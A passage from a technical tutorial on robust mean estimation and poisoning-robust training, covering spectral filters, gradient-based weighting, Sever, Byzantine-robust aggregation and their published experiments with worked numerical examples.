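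To prove it, split T into the surviving clean points G and the poisoned points B, with means μ_G and μ_B and covariance matrices Σ_G and Σ_B. Let D be the distance between the two means and v the direction from one to the other. The variance of a mixture is the average variance within its parts plus the variance between their means:

vᵀΣ_T v = (1 − ε) vᵀΣ_G v + ε vᵀΣ_B v + ε(1 − ε)D²

The left side is at most 1 + λ, and the term for B cannot be negative. By stability, the average squared distance of the clean points from μ along v is at least 1 − δ²/ε. Measuring from μ_G instead of μ lowers this by at most δ². Since δ ≥ ε, the term for G is at least 1 − 2δ²/ε, which leaves

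ε(1 − ε)D² ≤ λ + 2δ²/ε

Because ε is below one half, 1 − ε is at least one half, and so

D ≤ √(2λ/ε) + 2δ/ε

The sample mean equals μ_G + ε(μ_B − μ_G), and stability puts μ_G within δ of μ. Therefore

‖μ_T − μ‖ ≤ δ + εD ≤ 3δ + √(2ελ)

Diakonikolas and Kane use the same argument without tracking the constants. It also works when the points have unequal weights, as long as the weighted data are within total variation distance ε of the uniform distribution on the clean sample.

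### The basic filter

If the largest eigenvalue is small, we can return the sample mean. If it is large, some of the poisoned points must lie far from the mean along its eigenvector. For clean data with identity covariance and Gaussian tails, the algorithm is as follows.

1. Remove points that are much farther than √d from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, the largest eigenvalue, and its eigenvector v.
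3. If the eigenvalue is at most 1 + Cε log(1/ε), for a suitable constant C, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto v and find a distance t beyond which there are several times as many points as clean data could put there.
5. Delete every point beyond t and go back to step 2.

Step 4 always succeeds when C is large enough. Suppose no such t existed. Then the share of points beyond any distance t would be at most roughly a few times e^(−t²/2). With tails this thin, the poisoned points, which make up only a share ε of the data, could add at most order ε log(1/ε) to the variance. This contradicts the excess variance found in step 3.

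Less than a third of the points beyond t are clean, so over the whole run the filter deletes fewer than half as many clean points as poisoned ones, and therefore fewer than εn/2 clean points. The remaining points are still close to a stable sample, so the certificate lemma applies to the final mean.

The method can remove some clean points along with the outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of projecting onto the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear classifiers under malicious noise. That earlier filter removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

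### The filter on the 100-dimensional example

With 5% of the data at distance 10 in one direction, the variance in that direction is

0.95 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.05 · 10² = 5.70

and the variance in every perpendicular direction is 0.95. The top eigenvector is therefore (1, …, 1)/10, the direction the defender didn't know. The sample mean lies at 0.5 along it and the poison at 10. Deleting everything more than 5 from the sample mean removes all the poison and about three in a million clean points. The new mean is almost exactly right, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and the filter stops.

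Scattering the poisoned points with normally distributed coordinates, as before, does not hide them. The variance along the same direction is 3.30, and discarding points beyond distance 5 removes 99% of the poisoned ones.

An adversary does better by moving the poison inwards. With the poison at distance 2, the variance is 0.95 + 0.19 = 1.14. The filter code Diakonikolas and colleagues released uses the limit 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.45 here, so it would return the sample mean without deleting anything. But the sample mean is off by only 0.1. Filtering anyway would not help, because the 5% of points farthest from the mean along this direction are all clean.

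| Distance of the poison | Variance along its direction | Error of the sample mean | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.70 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| 3.2 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If all the poison sits at one point and the variance stays under the limit, the poison can cause an error of at most about 0.16. This figure is the same in 10,000 dimensions, where the sample mean could be off by 5. The certificate lemma gives a looser bound. For poison at distance 2, with δ = 0.11 and λ = 0.14, it guarantees an error of at most 0.45.

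### Removing points at random

When we know only that the clean data has bounded variance, clean points may also lie far from the mean. There may be no distance beyond which most points are poisoned, so the filter deletes points at random instead of using a cutoff.

1. Compute the mean, the covariance matrix, the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector v. If the eigenvalue is below the limit, return the mean.
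2. Take the εn points farthest from the mean along v, and give each a score equal to its squared distance along v. Every other point scores zero.
3. Delete each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.
4. Repeat with the points that are left.

Stability ensures that the poisoned points have at least half of the total score. Removing any ε share of the clean points changes their variance only slightly, so no such share can have a large total score. Most of the excess variance must then come from the poisoned points. Each round therefore deletes, in expectation, at least as many poisoned points as clean ones.

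An unlucky round may still delete more clean points than poisoned ones, but this usually does little harm. The damage can be measured by the number of clean points missing plus the number of poisoned points remaining. This count starts at 2εn, because the adversary has deleted εn clean points and added εn poisoned ones. Deleting a clean point raises the count by one, and deleting a poisoned point lowers it by one. Since the filter deletes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones on average, the count does not rise on average. It also cannot fall below zero, so the probability that it ever reaches 6εn, three times its starting value, is at most one third.

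So with probability at least two thirds, the count never exceeds 6εn. In that case, at least a 1 − 6ε fraction of the clean sample survives, and the certificate lemma still applies if the clean sample is stable for 6ε. This guarantee allows the filter to be wrong about individual points, and even in some rounds.

The coin tosses for different points need not be independent. One can draw a single random threshold and delete every point whose score exceeds it. Tossing a separate coin for each point instead makes the chance of failure exponentially small in εn. One can also avoid randomness by reducing each point's weight in proportion to its score, but this may take as many as εn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the randomised versions usually need only a few rounds on real data sets with planted outliers.

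In the 100-dimensional example, the 5% of points with positive scores are exactly the poisoned ones. They all have the same score, so the first round deletes them all.

### Error and sample size

As in one dimension, the error depends on what we know about the clean data. The last two columns of the table use ε = 1%, d = 1,000 and σ = 1, and omit constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | Order of the sample size | Error | Examples |
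|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity covariance, sub-Gaussian tails | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.021 | 10 million |
| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 0.032 | 1 million |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | (d/ε) log d | 0.1 | 700,000 |

Under weaker assumptions, the error due to corruption is larger, so less data is needed to bring the random error, about √(d/n), down to the same level. All three rates match the unavoidable error up to constants. For exactly Gaussian data, the unavoidable error is only of order ε, but there is evidence that no polynomial-time method reaches it under strong contamination.

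The first two rows require a known covariance. If that covariance is not the identity, we can rescale the data first. If we know only an upper bound, the filter has to allow much more variance. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) sets the limit at 9 for this case. With that limit, the filter would accept the poison at distance 10, because it produces a variance of only 5.70, and return a mean that is off by 0.5. The filter would still detect the poison at distance 100 in 10,000 dimensions, which produces a variance of 476.

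Lai and colleagues instead use the eigenvectors to split the space in half. They first reduce the influence of extreme points, which brings the total variance over all directions close to d. Clean data already account for variance of about 1 in each direction, so at most half of the directions can have much excess variance. The sample mean is accurate in the other half, for much the same reason as in the certificate lemma. The method keeps the estimate for that half, projects the data onto the remaining d/2 directions, and repeats for about log₂ d rounds. The errors from these rounds are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the total error is about √log d times that of the filter. This factor is only about 4 in a million dimensions.

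### Weights and faster algorithms

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a version that assigns weights to the points instead of deleting any. Each weight must lie between 0 and 1/((1 − ε)n), and the weights must sum to one. By the weighted form of the certificate lemma, if such weights leave no direction with large variance, the weighted mean is a good estimate. Equal weights on the surviving clean points meet these conditions, so suitable weights exist.

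Finding suitable weights would be a convex problem if we knew the true mean μ, because the variance around a fixed point is linear in the weights. The variance around the weighted mean is not linear, because that mean changes with the weights. So when the current weights have too much variance in a direction v, the algorithm holds their mean fixed and measures the spread around it along v. The good weights have less spread around that point than the current ones, so a linear inequality separates the two. The ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, can use a series of these inequalities to find suitable weights. This version needs only stability and runs in polynomial time, but it is too slow for practical use.

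The filter is faster, but in the worst case it may still need about d rounds, each with an eigenvector computation that takes time of order nd, for a total of about nd². Reading the data takes only nd. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) removed the extra factor of d by starting from a guess ν for the mean. With ν fixed, choosing weights to minimize the greatest spread around it in any direction is a convex problem. If the minimum is small, the weighted mean is accurate. If it is large, ν must be far from the true mean μ, because an error in ν adds ‖ν − μ‖² to the spread of the clean points in the direction of the error. The solution of the dual problem then gives a new guess that is closer to μ by a constant factor.

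The running time of that method includes a power of 1/ε. According to Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, the best bound before theirs was the smaller of nd/ε⁶ and nd², up to logarithms. At ε = 5%, 1/ε⁶ is 64 million, so nd/ε⁶ is the smaller of the two only above 64 million dimensions. Their own method takes time of about nd for any ε. It scores a point x by

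(x − μ_T)ᵀ U (x − μ_T), where U = exp(aΣ_T) / tr exp(aΣ_T)

The matrix U has trace one and gives more weight to directions with more variance. When a = 0, the score is proportional to the squared distance from the mean, and when a is very large, the score depends only on the top eigenvector. With intermediate values of a, the score takes several high-variance directions into account at once, so an adversary cannot slow the algorithm down by spreading the corruption over many of them.

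A method that is fast in theory may not be usable in practice. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) restates a guarantee for another fast estimator, by Depersin and Lecué, which divides the data into blocks. In that paper's version, the number of blocks k must be at least 300 times the number of outliers, and the failure probability includes a term exp(−k/180000). The guarantee therefore applies only when at most a third of a percent of the data is corrupted, and getting the failure probability below 1% takes more than 800,000 blocks. Fast methods can also require more prior knowledge. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) notes that one nearly-linear-time guarantee needs a known upper bound on the covariance, while a slower polynomial-time method does not.

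### Gradient descent on the weights

Gradient descent failed earlier because the average loss was the wrong objective. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, showed that it succeeds on the weights of the points. The objective is

f(w) = largest eigenvalue of Σ_w, with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/((1 − 2ε)n)

where Σ_w is the weighted covariance matrix. This function is not convex, so one would expect gradient descent to get stuck at bad solutions. The 2020 result is that there are none: for clean Gaussian data and a large enough sample, every stationary point gives a weighted mean within order ε√log(1/ε) of the truth.

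The proof looks at the effect of moving a little weight from one point to another. Let v be the direction of greatest variance and μ_w the weighted mean. The derivative of the variance along v with respect to wᵢ is

(v·(xᵢ − μ_w))² − (v·μ_w)²

The last term is the same for every point, so moving weight from a distant point to a nearer one lowers the variance. At a stationary point no such move is possible, so every point with positive weight must be at least as close to μ_w along v as every point whose weight could still increase.

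Suppose μ_w is off by r, where r is much larger than ε√log(1/ε). By the certificate lemma, the variance along v exceeds 1 by at least order r²/ε. Clean points cannot account for this excess, so it must come from the poisoned points, whose total weight is at most about 2ε. At least one poisoned point with positive weight must therefore have a squared distance of at least order r²/ε².

At most (1 − 2ε)n points can have the maximum weight, so at least 2εn points can take more. At most εn of those are poisoned, so at least εn are clean. By stability, at least one of these clean points has a squared distance from the true mean of at most order log(1/ε), which is much smaller than r²/ε². Moving weight from the poisoned point to this clean one would lower the variance, so the weights were not at a stationary point.

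Gradient descent reaches only approximate stationary points, and the largest eigenvalue isn't differentiable where two directions tie for the greatest variance. Cheng and colleagues address both problems by applying the argument to a smoothed version of the objective. Their algorithm can start from any allowed weights. At each step, it finds the direction of greatest variance, takes a gradient step on the weights, and projects them back to the allowed range.

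The proven bound on the number of steps is about n²d⁴, or nd³/ε with a smoother objective. For d = 100, ε = 10% and n = 10,000, the bounds are 10¹⁶ and 10¹¹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the experiments by Anderson and Phillips described below, 15 steps were enough. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) continues this work for clean data with bounded p-th moments. It updates the weights with mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent.

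### Experiments with plenty of data

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on a laptop. They found that a direct implementation often removed no outliers because the constants in the proofs are so conservative. They then measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, which the corrupted points may have shifted, and adjusted the tail test until it removed roughly an ε fraction of the points.

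The main test used 100 to 400 dimensions and 1,000 examples per dimension, with 10% of the data poisoned. In half of the poisoned points, each coordinate was either equal to the true mean or 1 below it. The other half were 1 below the true mean in nearly every coordinate, with a few large values in the first two. We calculate from this description that the poison moves the sample mean by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400, while random error in the mean of the clean points is about 0.03.

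The errors of the sample mean, pruning, the geometric median, and a method based on random subsets all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as the error of the clean points' mean. Lai and colleagues' method came second, also with a much smaller error than the other four. But none of the poison was designed against the filter, so the results show typical rather than worst-case accuracy.

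The filter can also estimate a covariance matrix by looking for quadratic functions of the data whose variance is too large. This needs on the order of d²/ε² examples. In tests with 5% of the data poisoned and up to 100 dimensions, the filter's error beyond that of the clean sample was around 10⁻⁴ in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai and colleagues' method.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on real genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A well-known study had found that the two directions of greatest variance in these data reproduce a map of Europe. They took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added poisoned points, which destroyed the map. Pruning did not restore it, but the filter mostly did. The filter also removed some real people from the data, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and a small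 group that differs from the majority is hard to distinguish from poison with any method of this kind.

### Experiments with few examples

The theory requires many more examples than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested what happens with fewer. The table gives average errors over five runs with 500 dimensions, standard Gaussian clean data, and simple corruption at their default rate of 10%.

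| Method | Error, n = 500 | Time, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | under 0.001 s | 2.74 |
| Filter, original limit | 13.49 | 0.5 s | 17.06 |
| Filter, corrected limit | 1.07 | 0.2 s | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scores, original limit | 20.81 | 2.7 s | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scores, corrected limit | 1.04 | 0.7 s | 1.70 |
| Dimension halving | 1.14 | 0.8 s | 1.76 |
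| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 82 s | 1.68 |

With the original limit, the filter did far worse than no defence. When 10% of the data is corrupted, the limit is 1.69. But with as many dimensions as examples, even a clean Gaussian sample has a largest eigenvalue of about 4, because there are too few points to average out the noise in every direction. The filter therefore kept deleting examples until hardly any remained.

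Anderson and Phillips replaced the limit with

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

which is about 6 for n = d = 500. Clean data almost never exceed it. The errors then fell to nearly those of a sample with no poison, which we can calculate as about 1.05 for n = 500 and 1.67 for n = 200. The higher limit lets more poison through, but in such small samples its effect is lost in the random error.

They also tested an adversary who only deletes clean points, removing the 10% that lie farthest in one direction. No method did better than the sample mean. This deletion lowers the variance in that direction, leaving no excess variance to detect. In a large Gaussian sample, it moves the mean by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

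The results were worse on data from trained models. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for an area of study. They fed these to four language models and took the vector each model produced for the word. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland vectors when up to 45% of the data came from the area-of-study sentences.

The filter failed badly, even with the corrected limit, and it was also much worse than the sample mean on farmland vectors alone. It assumes that clean data vary equally in all directions, but these vectors do not, even after rescaling by their average variance. A direction in which clean vectors naturally vary a lot therefore looks like an attack. Filtering with quantum entropy scores came close to the mean of the clean vectors, but only with an extra rule to stop after deleting twice the expected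 share of poison. Without this rule, it also did much worse.

One test used image vectors, with cats as the clean data and dogs as the poison. Even with many more images than dimensions, only the quantum entropy scores and a coordinate-wise median-of-means clearly beat the sample mean.

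## Training with robust gradients

Gradient descent needs the mean of a set of vectors at every step, and the filter can estimate a mean from corrupted data. Let F(θ) be the expected loss on a new clean example. Under mild conditions its gradient is

∇F(θ) = E[∇ℓ(θ, z)]

which is the mean of the clean per-example gradients at θ. The training set supplies n gradients, and the adversary controls at most εn of them. Any robust mean estimator can therefore take the place of the average:

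θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ is a robust mean of ∇ℓ(θₜ, z₁), …, ∇ℓ(θₜ, zₙ)

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) proposed this method in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, using Lai and colleagues' dimension halving to estimate the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues developed the same idea independently.

The training data are the 99 clean examples with slope 2 and the poisoned example x = 693, y = −3466. At an estimated slope of 0, every clean gradient is −2 and the poisoned gradient is about 2.4 million. A robust mean of the 100 gradients is −2, so with step size 0.5 the estimate moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and converges to 2. Plain gradient descent with the same step size diverged on these data.

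### How gradient errors affect the result

A robust gradient still has some error, and training may take thousands of steps, so we need to know whether the errors build up. Suppose the curvature of F lies between m and M in every direction, with m above zero. (F is then m-strongly convex and M-smooth.) Let θ* be the minimum of F, and let every robust gradient be within ζ of the true one:

gₜ = ∇F(θₜ) + eₜ, with ‖eₜ‖ ≤ ζ

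Because ∇F(θ*) = 0, we can write ∇F(θₜ) = H(θₜ − θ*), where H is the average of F's second-derivative matrix along the line from θ* to θₜ. The eigenvalues of H lie between m and M. Substituting this into the step gives

θₜ₊₁ − θ* = (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ*) − ηeₜ

If η is at most 1/M, the eigenvalues of I − ηH lie between 0 and 1 − ηm. The distance rₜ = ‖θₜ − θ*‖ therefore satisfies

rₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηm) rₜ + ηζ

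and applying this repeatedly gives

rₜ ≤ (1 − ηm)ᵗ r₀ + ηζ(1 + (1 − ηm) + (1 − ηm)² + …) ≤ (1 − ηm)ᵗ r₀ + ζ/m

The first term shrinks to zero, so the final distance from the minimum is at most ζ/m. The gradient errors do not build up because each step also shrinks the effect of earlier ones. No better bound holds in general. If F(θ) = m‖θ‖²/2 and the gradient error is the same vector of length ζ at every step, gradient descent settles at distance ζ/m from the minimum.

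When the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the filter gives ζ of order σ√ε, and the trained model is within order σ√ε/m of the best one. This bound does not include the number of parameters, but it grows as the curvature m shrinks. With σ = 1, ε = 1% and the constants set to 1, the bound is 0.1 for m = 1 and 10 for m = 0.01. Curvature that small is common in regression, where it means the inputs hardly vary in some direction.

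This argument has a gap because the parameters θₜ depend on the training data. A guarantee about the gradients at one fixed θ does not cover a θ computed from the same data. One remedy is to use fresh examples at every step. Another is to assume or prove that the clean gradients satisfy the guarantee's conditions at every θ simultaneously.

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that the reduction does not depend on gradient descent. It considers a clean distribution and a second one within total variation distance ε of it, both with gradients of bounded covariance at every θ, and bounds the clean loss of the model that minimizes loss on the second. The second distribution's average gradient is zero at that model, so the clean average gradient has length at most of order σ√ε. The paper notes that the resulting bound for regression is not necessarily optimal.

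### Far from the answer, the gradients vary more

In linear regression, σ is not a constant. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the label noise has standard deviation s, and the current weights are at distance r from the true ones. The greatest variance of a clean example's gradient in any direction is then

2r² + s²

With s = 1, this is 201 at r = 10 and 1 at the true weights. So a filter with a fixed limit would either delete clean examples early in training or let too much poisoned data through at the end.

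The robust gradient's error is therefore at most C√ε(√2·r + s) for some constant C. In this example the curvature of F is 1 in every direction, so with η = 1 the distance after each step is just the error of the gradient:

rₜ₊₁ ≤ C√ε(√2·rₜ + s)

The distance shrinks to order s√ε if C√(2ε) is less than 1. For C = 3, this means ε must be below about 5.6%. Above that limit, the error in the gradient can be as large as the gradient itself, and training may make no progress.

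Prasad and colleagues saw this in simulations. As they raised the corrupted share, convergence slowed, and beyond some share the weights stayed where they started. At lower shares the error rose in proportion to ε. This is better than the general bound, which grows as √ε, as one would hope with Gaussian data.

Their main simulation used d features and 1,000 examples per feature. They corrupted 10% of the data, setting the labels to 0 and making the inputs about d times as long as the clean ones. As d grew, their method's error stayed near 0.1, while the errors of least squares, Huber regression and alternating trimmed regression all rose. The error also rose for a more direct method, which robustly estimates the means of yx and xxᵀ and puts them into the least-squares formula. That method's error grows with the length of the true weight vector. In a similar test of logistic regression, the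 ordinary fit got nearly every label wrong. The simulations test the method only against crude corruption, since a check on input length would have caught the corrupted examples.

They also reconstructed photographs of faces with blocks of pixels covered up. Their method had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.13 for a robust method designed for this task. The best possible error with their linear model was 0.05. On some images every method failed.

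The method requires a value for ε, which ordinary cross-validation cannot choose because the held-out data are corrupted too, and corruption distorts the average held-out loss just as it distorts the average training loss. Prasad and colleagues train one model for each candidate value and compare the models in pairs. For each pair, they find the region where the first model assigns a higher probability density than the second. Each model predicts what share of clean data should fall in that region, and the model whose prediction is closer to the share in the held-out data wins. The model that lost the fewest comparisons did about as well as one trained with the true ε. The procedure requires models that assign probabilities to data, and it works best when models with similar predictions also have similar parameters.

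### Sever

Filtering at every step takes a lot of computation, since finding a top eigenvector takes more work than computing an average. Sever, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, filters only after the model has finished training. It then repeats the training and filtering in a loop, and it works with any ordinary training method.

1. Train the model on the current data set S, to get parameters θ.
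2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at θ, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Put these centred gradients in a matrix with one row per example, and find its top singular vector v. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its centred gradient's projection onto v.
5. If the average score is at most cσ², for a suitable constant c, return θ.
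6. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random between 0 and the highest score, delete every example that scores at least the threshold, and go back to step 1.

(The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with cσ in step 5, but the proof needs the average and σ².)

Least squares on the one-poison data gives a slope of −5. At that slope, each clean example has a gradient of −7, the poisoned example has a gradient of 693, and the average is 0. The scores are 49 for each clean example and 480,249 for the poisoned one. Sever's first round always deletes the poisoned example, and the chance that the threshold is low enough to delete clean ones too is only about 1 in 10,000. Retraining then gives a slope of 2. The other two poisoned examples, (x = 99, y = −502) and (x = 1, y = −698), also have a gradient of 693 at slope −5, so Sever treats all three alike, whereas a check on the inputs or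 on the loss would treat them differently.

Poisoned data can move the minimum only through its gradients, so the gradients are the right quantity to check. If the poisoned gradients are no larger than the clean ones, they can cancel the clean gradients only by pointing in roughly the same direction as each other, which raises the variance along that direction.

### What the theorem promises

Sever's theorem has two conditions. There must be a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples such that, at every θ in the allowed region,

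- their gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction
- their average gradient is within σ√ε of ∇F(θ)

The training method must also find a θ at which the average gradient over S has length at most γ. (If the allowed region has a boundary, it is enough that no small step inside the region lowers the average loss at a rate above γ.) Then, with probability at least 90%, Sever returns a θ with

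‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ γ + O(σ√ε)

for every ε below some constant. This is an approximate critical point of the clean loss, and the bound again does not depend on the number of parameters.

The proof follows the one for the random filter, with gradients in place of data points. The model and its gradients change between rounds, but the conditions hold at every θ, so the proof can use the same good set in every round. With probability at least 90%, the number of good examples missing plus the number of poisoned ones remaining never exceeds 10εn. When the filter stops, by the certificate lemma, the average of the remaining gradients is within order σ√ε of ∇F(θ). Training has already reduced the length of that average to γ, so adding this length to the distance from ∇F(θ) gives the bound on the length of ∇F(θ).

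For convex losses, a small gradient implies a small loss. The loss at the best θ* is at least F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·(θ* − θ), so

F(θ) − F(θ*) ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖

In a region of radius R, the excess loss is therefore of order (σ√ε + γ)R. If F is also m-strongly convex, θ is within ‖∇F(θ)‖/m of θ* and the excess loss is of order (εσ² + γ²)/m. The term for the corrupted share now scales with ε instead of √ε, because near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance.

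In linear regression, the variance of the gradients grows with the distance from the true weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore run Sever repeatedly, first on a large region and then on smaller ones, each around the previous result. Each run at least halves the radius until it reaches the final error, so the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the starting radius. If the noise has variance 1 and the inputs have bounded fourth moments and enough variance in every direction, the final weights are within order √ε of the true ones.

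The theorems for specific models are less impressive than the general one. The regression theorem assumes a sample size of order d⁵/ε². For the drug data described below, which has 410 features, that is about 10¹⁵ examples at ε = 10% if the constant is 1, and the experiment had 3,084. Logistic regression and support vector machines (linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y w·x}) need only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. But the guaranteed excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1%. For comparison, a model with all weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1. The classification results also assume that few inputs lie close to any hyperplane.

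### Filtering once per model or once per step

Diakonikolas and colleagues analysed both ways of using the filter. Filtering at every step reaches a critical point of the same accuracy and needs a weaker assumption, since the set of good examples may differ at each θ. Their version starts each step from the full data set, including the examples it deleted at the previous step, which makes it slower in practice. When they kept the deletions instead, only a few of the filtering steps removed anything, which is why Sever runs the filter rarely.

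Sever also works with any existing solver, including the least-squares formula for linear regression. However, every round of training except perhaps the last minimizes a poisoned objective. With gradient descent, the poison affects speed and stability, as when the curvature rose from 1 to 4,800. A closed formula or a solver that adapts to the curvature avoids this problem. Filtering at every step also avoids it, because the robust gradient is close to the gradient of the clean loss.

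### Experiments with Sever

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. They compared it with no defence and with four other defences that used the same loop but scored examples by the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the length of the gradient, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient.

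The first task was to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds by ridge regression. The experimenters designed the attack to make the model predict zero for every compound. They gave all the poisoned points the same negative label and placed their inputs near one multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the clean data, so that the poisoned gradients cancelled the clean ones at zero weights. They tuned how extreme the inputs and labels were until the poisoned points had ordinary scores under all the rival defences.

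The second task was to recognize spam in the Enron emails, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The classifier was a support vector machine, and the poisoned data came from an existing attack algorithm, in a version improved to get past checks on distance and loss. The table gives the worst result among the attacks tried on the spam data.

| Task | Poison | Error with clean data | Other methods | Sever |
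|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug data, squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51 to 2.33 | 1.42 |
| Enron spam, share misclassified | 1% | 3% | 13.43% to 20.48% | 7.34% |

With 1% poison, about 41 emails, Sever's error rose by roughly four percentage points and the others' by ten or more. On the drug data, Sever's advantage over the best rival was small, with an excess error of 0.19 against 0.28. Most rival defences there did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted clean examples, which increased the poison's share. With very little poison, however, every method did better than ordinary training on the clean data, apparently because the data set contained a few natural outliers.

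In a simulated classification task with 500 features, training on clean data gave 5.8% error. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, the error of the loss-based defence rose above 30%. Sever's error was at most 9.05% with up to 3% of the data poisoned.

The experimenters searched for the settings of these attacks that hurt Sever most, but they considered only attacks of a given form. They also used the clean data to set the penalty on large weights, and the true ε to set the share of examples to delete. In the regression tests, Sever deleted twice as many examples as were poisoned. A defender in practice would have to guess both the penalty and the share.

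### Poison that appears later

At 3% poison, Sever's worst error on the spam data was 13.53%, but its error was at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks. To understand the other six, Diakonikolas and colleagues looked at the scores and found that in the first round some poisoned emails scored extremely high while others scored about zero.

The hinge loss and its gradient are zero for any example that the model classifies correctly with enough margin. Suppose the adversary labels two groups of spam as legitimate, and the first group shifts the model so far that it also classifies the second group as legitimate with enough margin. The emails in the second group then have zero gradient, so they don't affect the model and the filter can't detect them. Once the filter deletes the first group and the model retrains, the model begins to reject spam of the second kind. The mislabelled emails in the second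 group then have positive loss and a large gradient, so they start to affect the model and the filter gives them high scores.

Two rounds of filtering were too few to remove all the poisoned examples. With a third round and fewer deletions per round, the error was at most 7.4% on all six attacks. This kind of hiding does not affect the theorem, because the full algorithm keeps filtering until the variance is low, and a poisoned example whose gradient is zero at a given θ does no harm there. A fixed number of rounds has no such guarantee. The experimenters knew they needed a third round because they could measure the error on clean test data.

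### Training across many machines

When many workers each send a gradient to a server, the server faces the same estimation problem, with one vector per worker. Blanchard and colleagues showed that no fixed linear combination of the gradients tolerates a Byzantine worker, and proposed a rule called Krum. Suppose at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, with n > 2f + 2. For each gradient, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other gradients. It then selects the gradient with the smallest total.

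Krum can't choose a report far from all the others, so the adversary no longer controls the step completely. But Krum relies on distances, which are a poor guide in many dimensions. Suppose 95 of 100 workers send gradients with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and the other five all send the same vector at distance 7 from the true gradient. Two honest reports are typically at squared distance 200 from each other, while the false report is at squared distance 149 from a typical honest one. Krum will therefore usually choose the false report, which is off by 7, although the attack would shift the plain average by only about 0.35. An honest report would be off by about 10, because a single report lacks the benefit of averaging. A variant that averages several of the best-scoring reports recovers some of that benefit. Because of this weakness, Krum's guarantee in d dimensions applies only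 while the true gradient is longer than a multiple of √d times the standard deviation in each direction.

Su and Xu, in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2019), had the server filter the reports instead. Suppose N examples are divided equally among n workers, of which q are Byzantine. Each honest report averages N/n examples, so its variance in any direction is about σ²n/N. The corrupted share of reports is q/n, and the filter's error from corruption is of order

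σ√(n/N) · √(q/n) = σ√(q/N)

Ordinary sampling error adds a term of order σ√(d/N). For a strongly convex expected loss, Su and Xu proved that training reaches an error of the same order as the sum of the two terms in about log N rounds. Byzantine workers don't change the order of the error as long as they don't outnumber the parameters. With a million examples, 1,000 parameters, 10 Byzantine workers out of 100 and σ = 1, the Byzantine term is about 0.003 and the sampling term is about 0.03. The result assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. If the workers are phones that belong to different people, for example, their honest reports differ even when each averages a great deal of data, and the filter has to allow for that.

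Farhadkhani and colleagues show that, for convex losses, false data can often steer the model almost as well as false gradients. Making every worker run trusted code would prevent false gradients but not false data, so it offers limited protection in this case. Robust aggregation is therefore also a defence against a worker whose data are poisoned.

Robust aggregation at the server helps little if the poisoned examples are spread across workers. Suppose 1% of all examples are poisoned at random and each worker holds 1,000. Practically every worker then has some poisoned data, so the server cannot rely on most reports being clean. The workers need to filter their own per-example gradients before averaging them.

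### Results from 2025 and 2026

The √ε in Sever's theorem comes from assuming only bounded variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in 2018 that every known method with a better rate needed either strong assumptions, such as Gaussian data, or heavy computation. Some recent work on regression uses heavy computation. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) obtains error with a nearly optimal dependence on the corrupted share by using the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a systematic way of replacing a hard problem with larger and larger convex ones. It estimates the weights without first estimating the covariance of the inputs, and uses the robust estimator to build one that also protects the privacy of individual examples.

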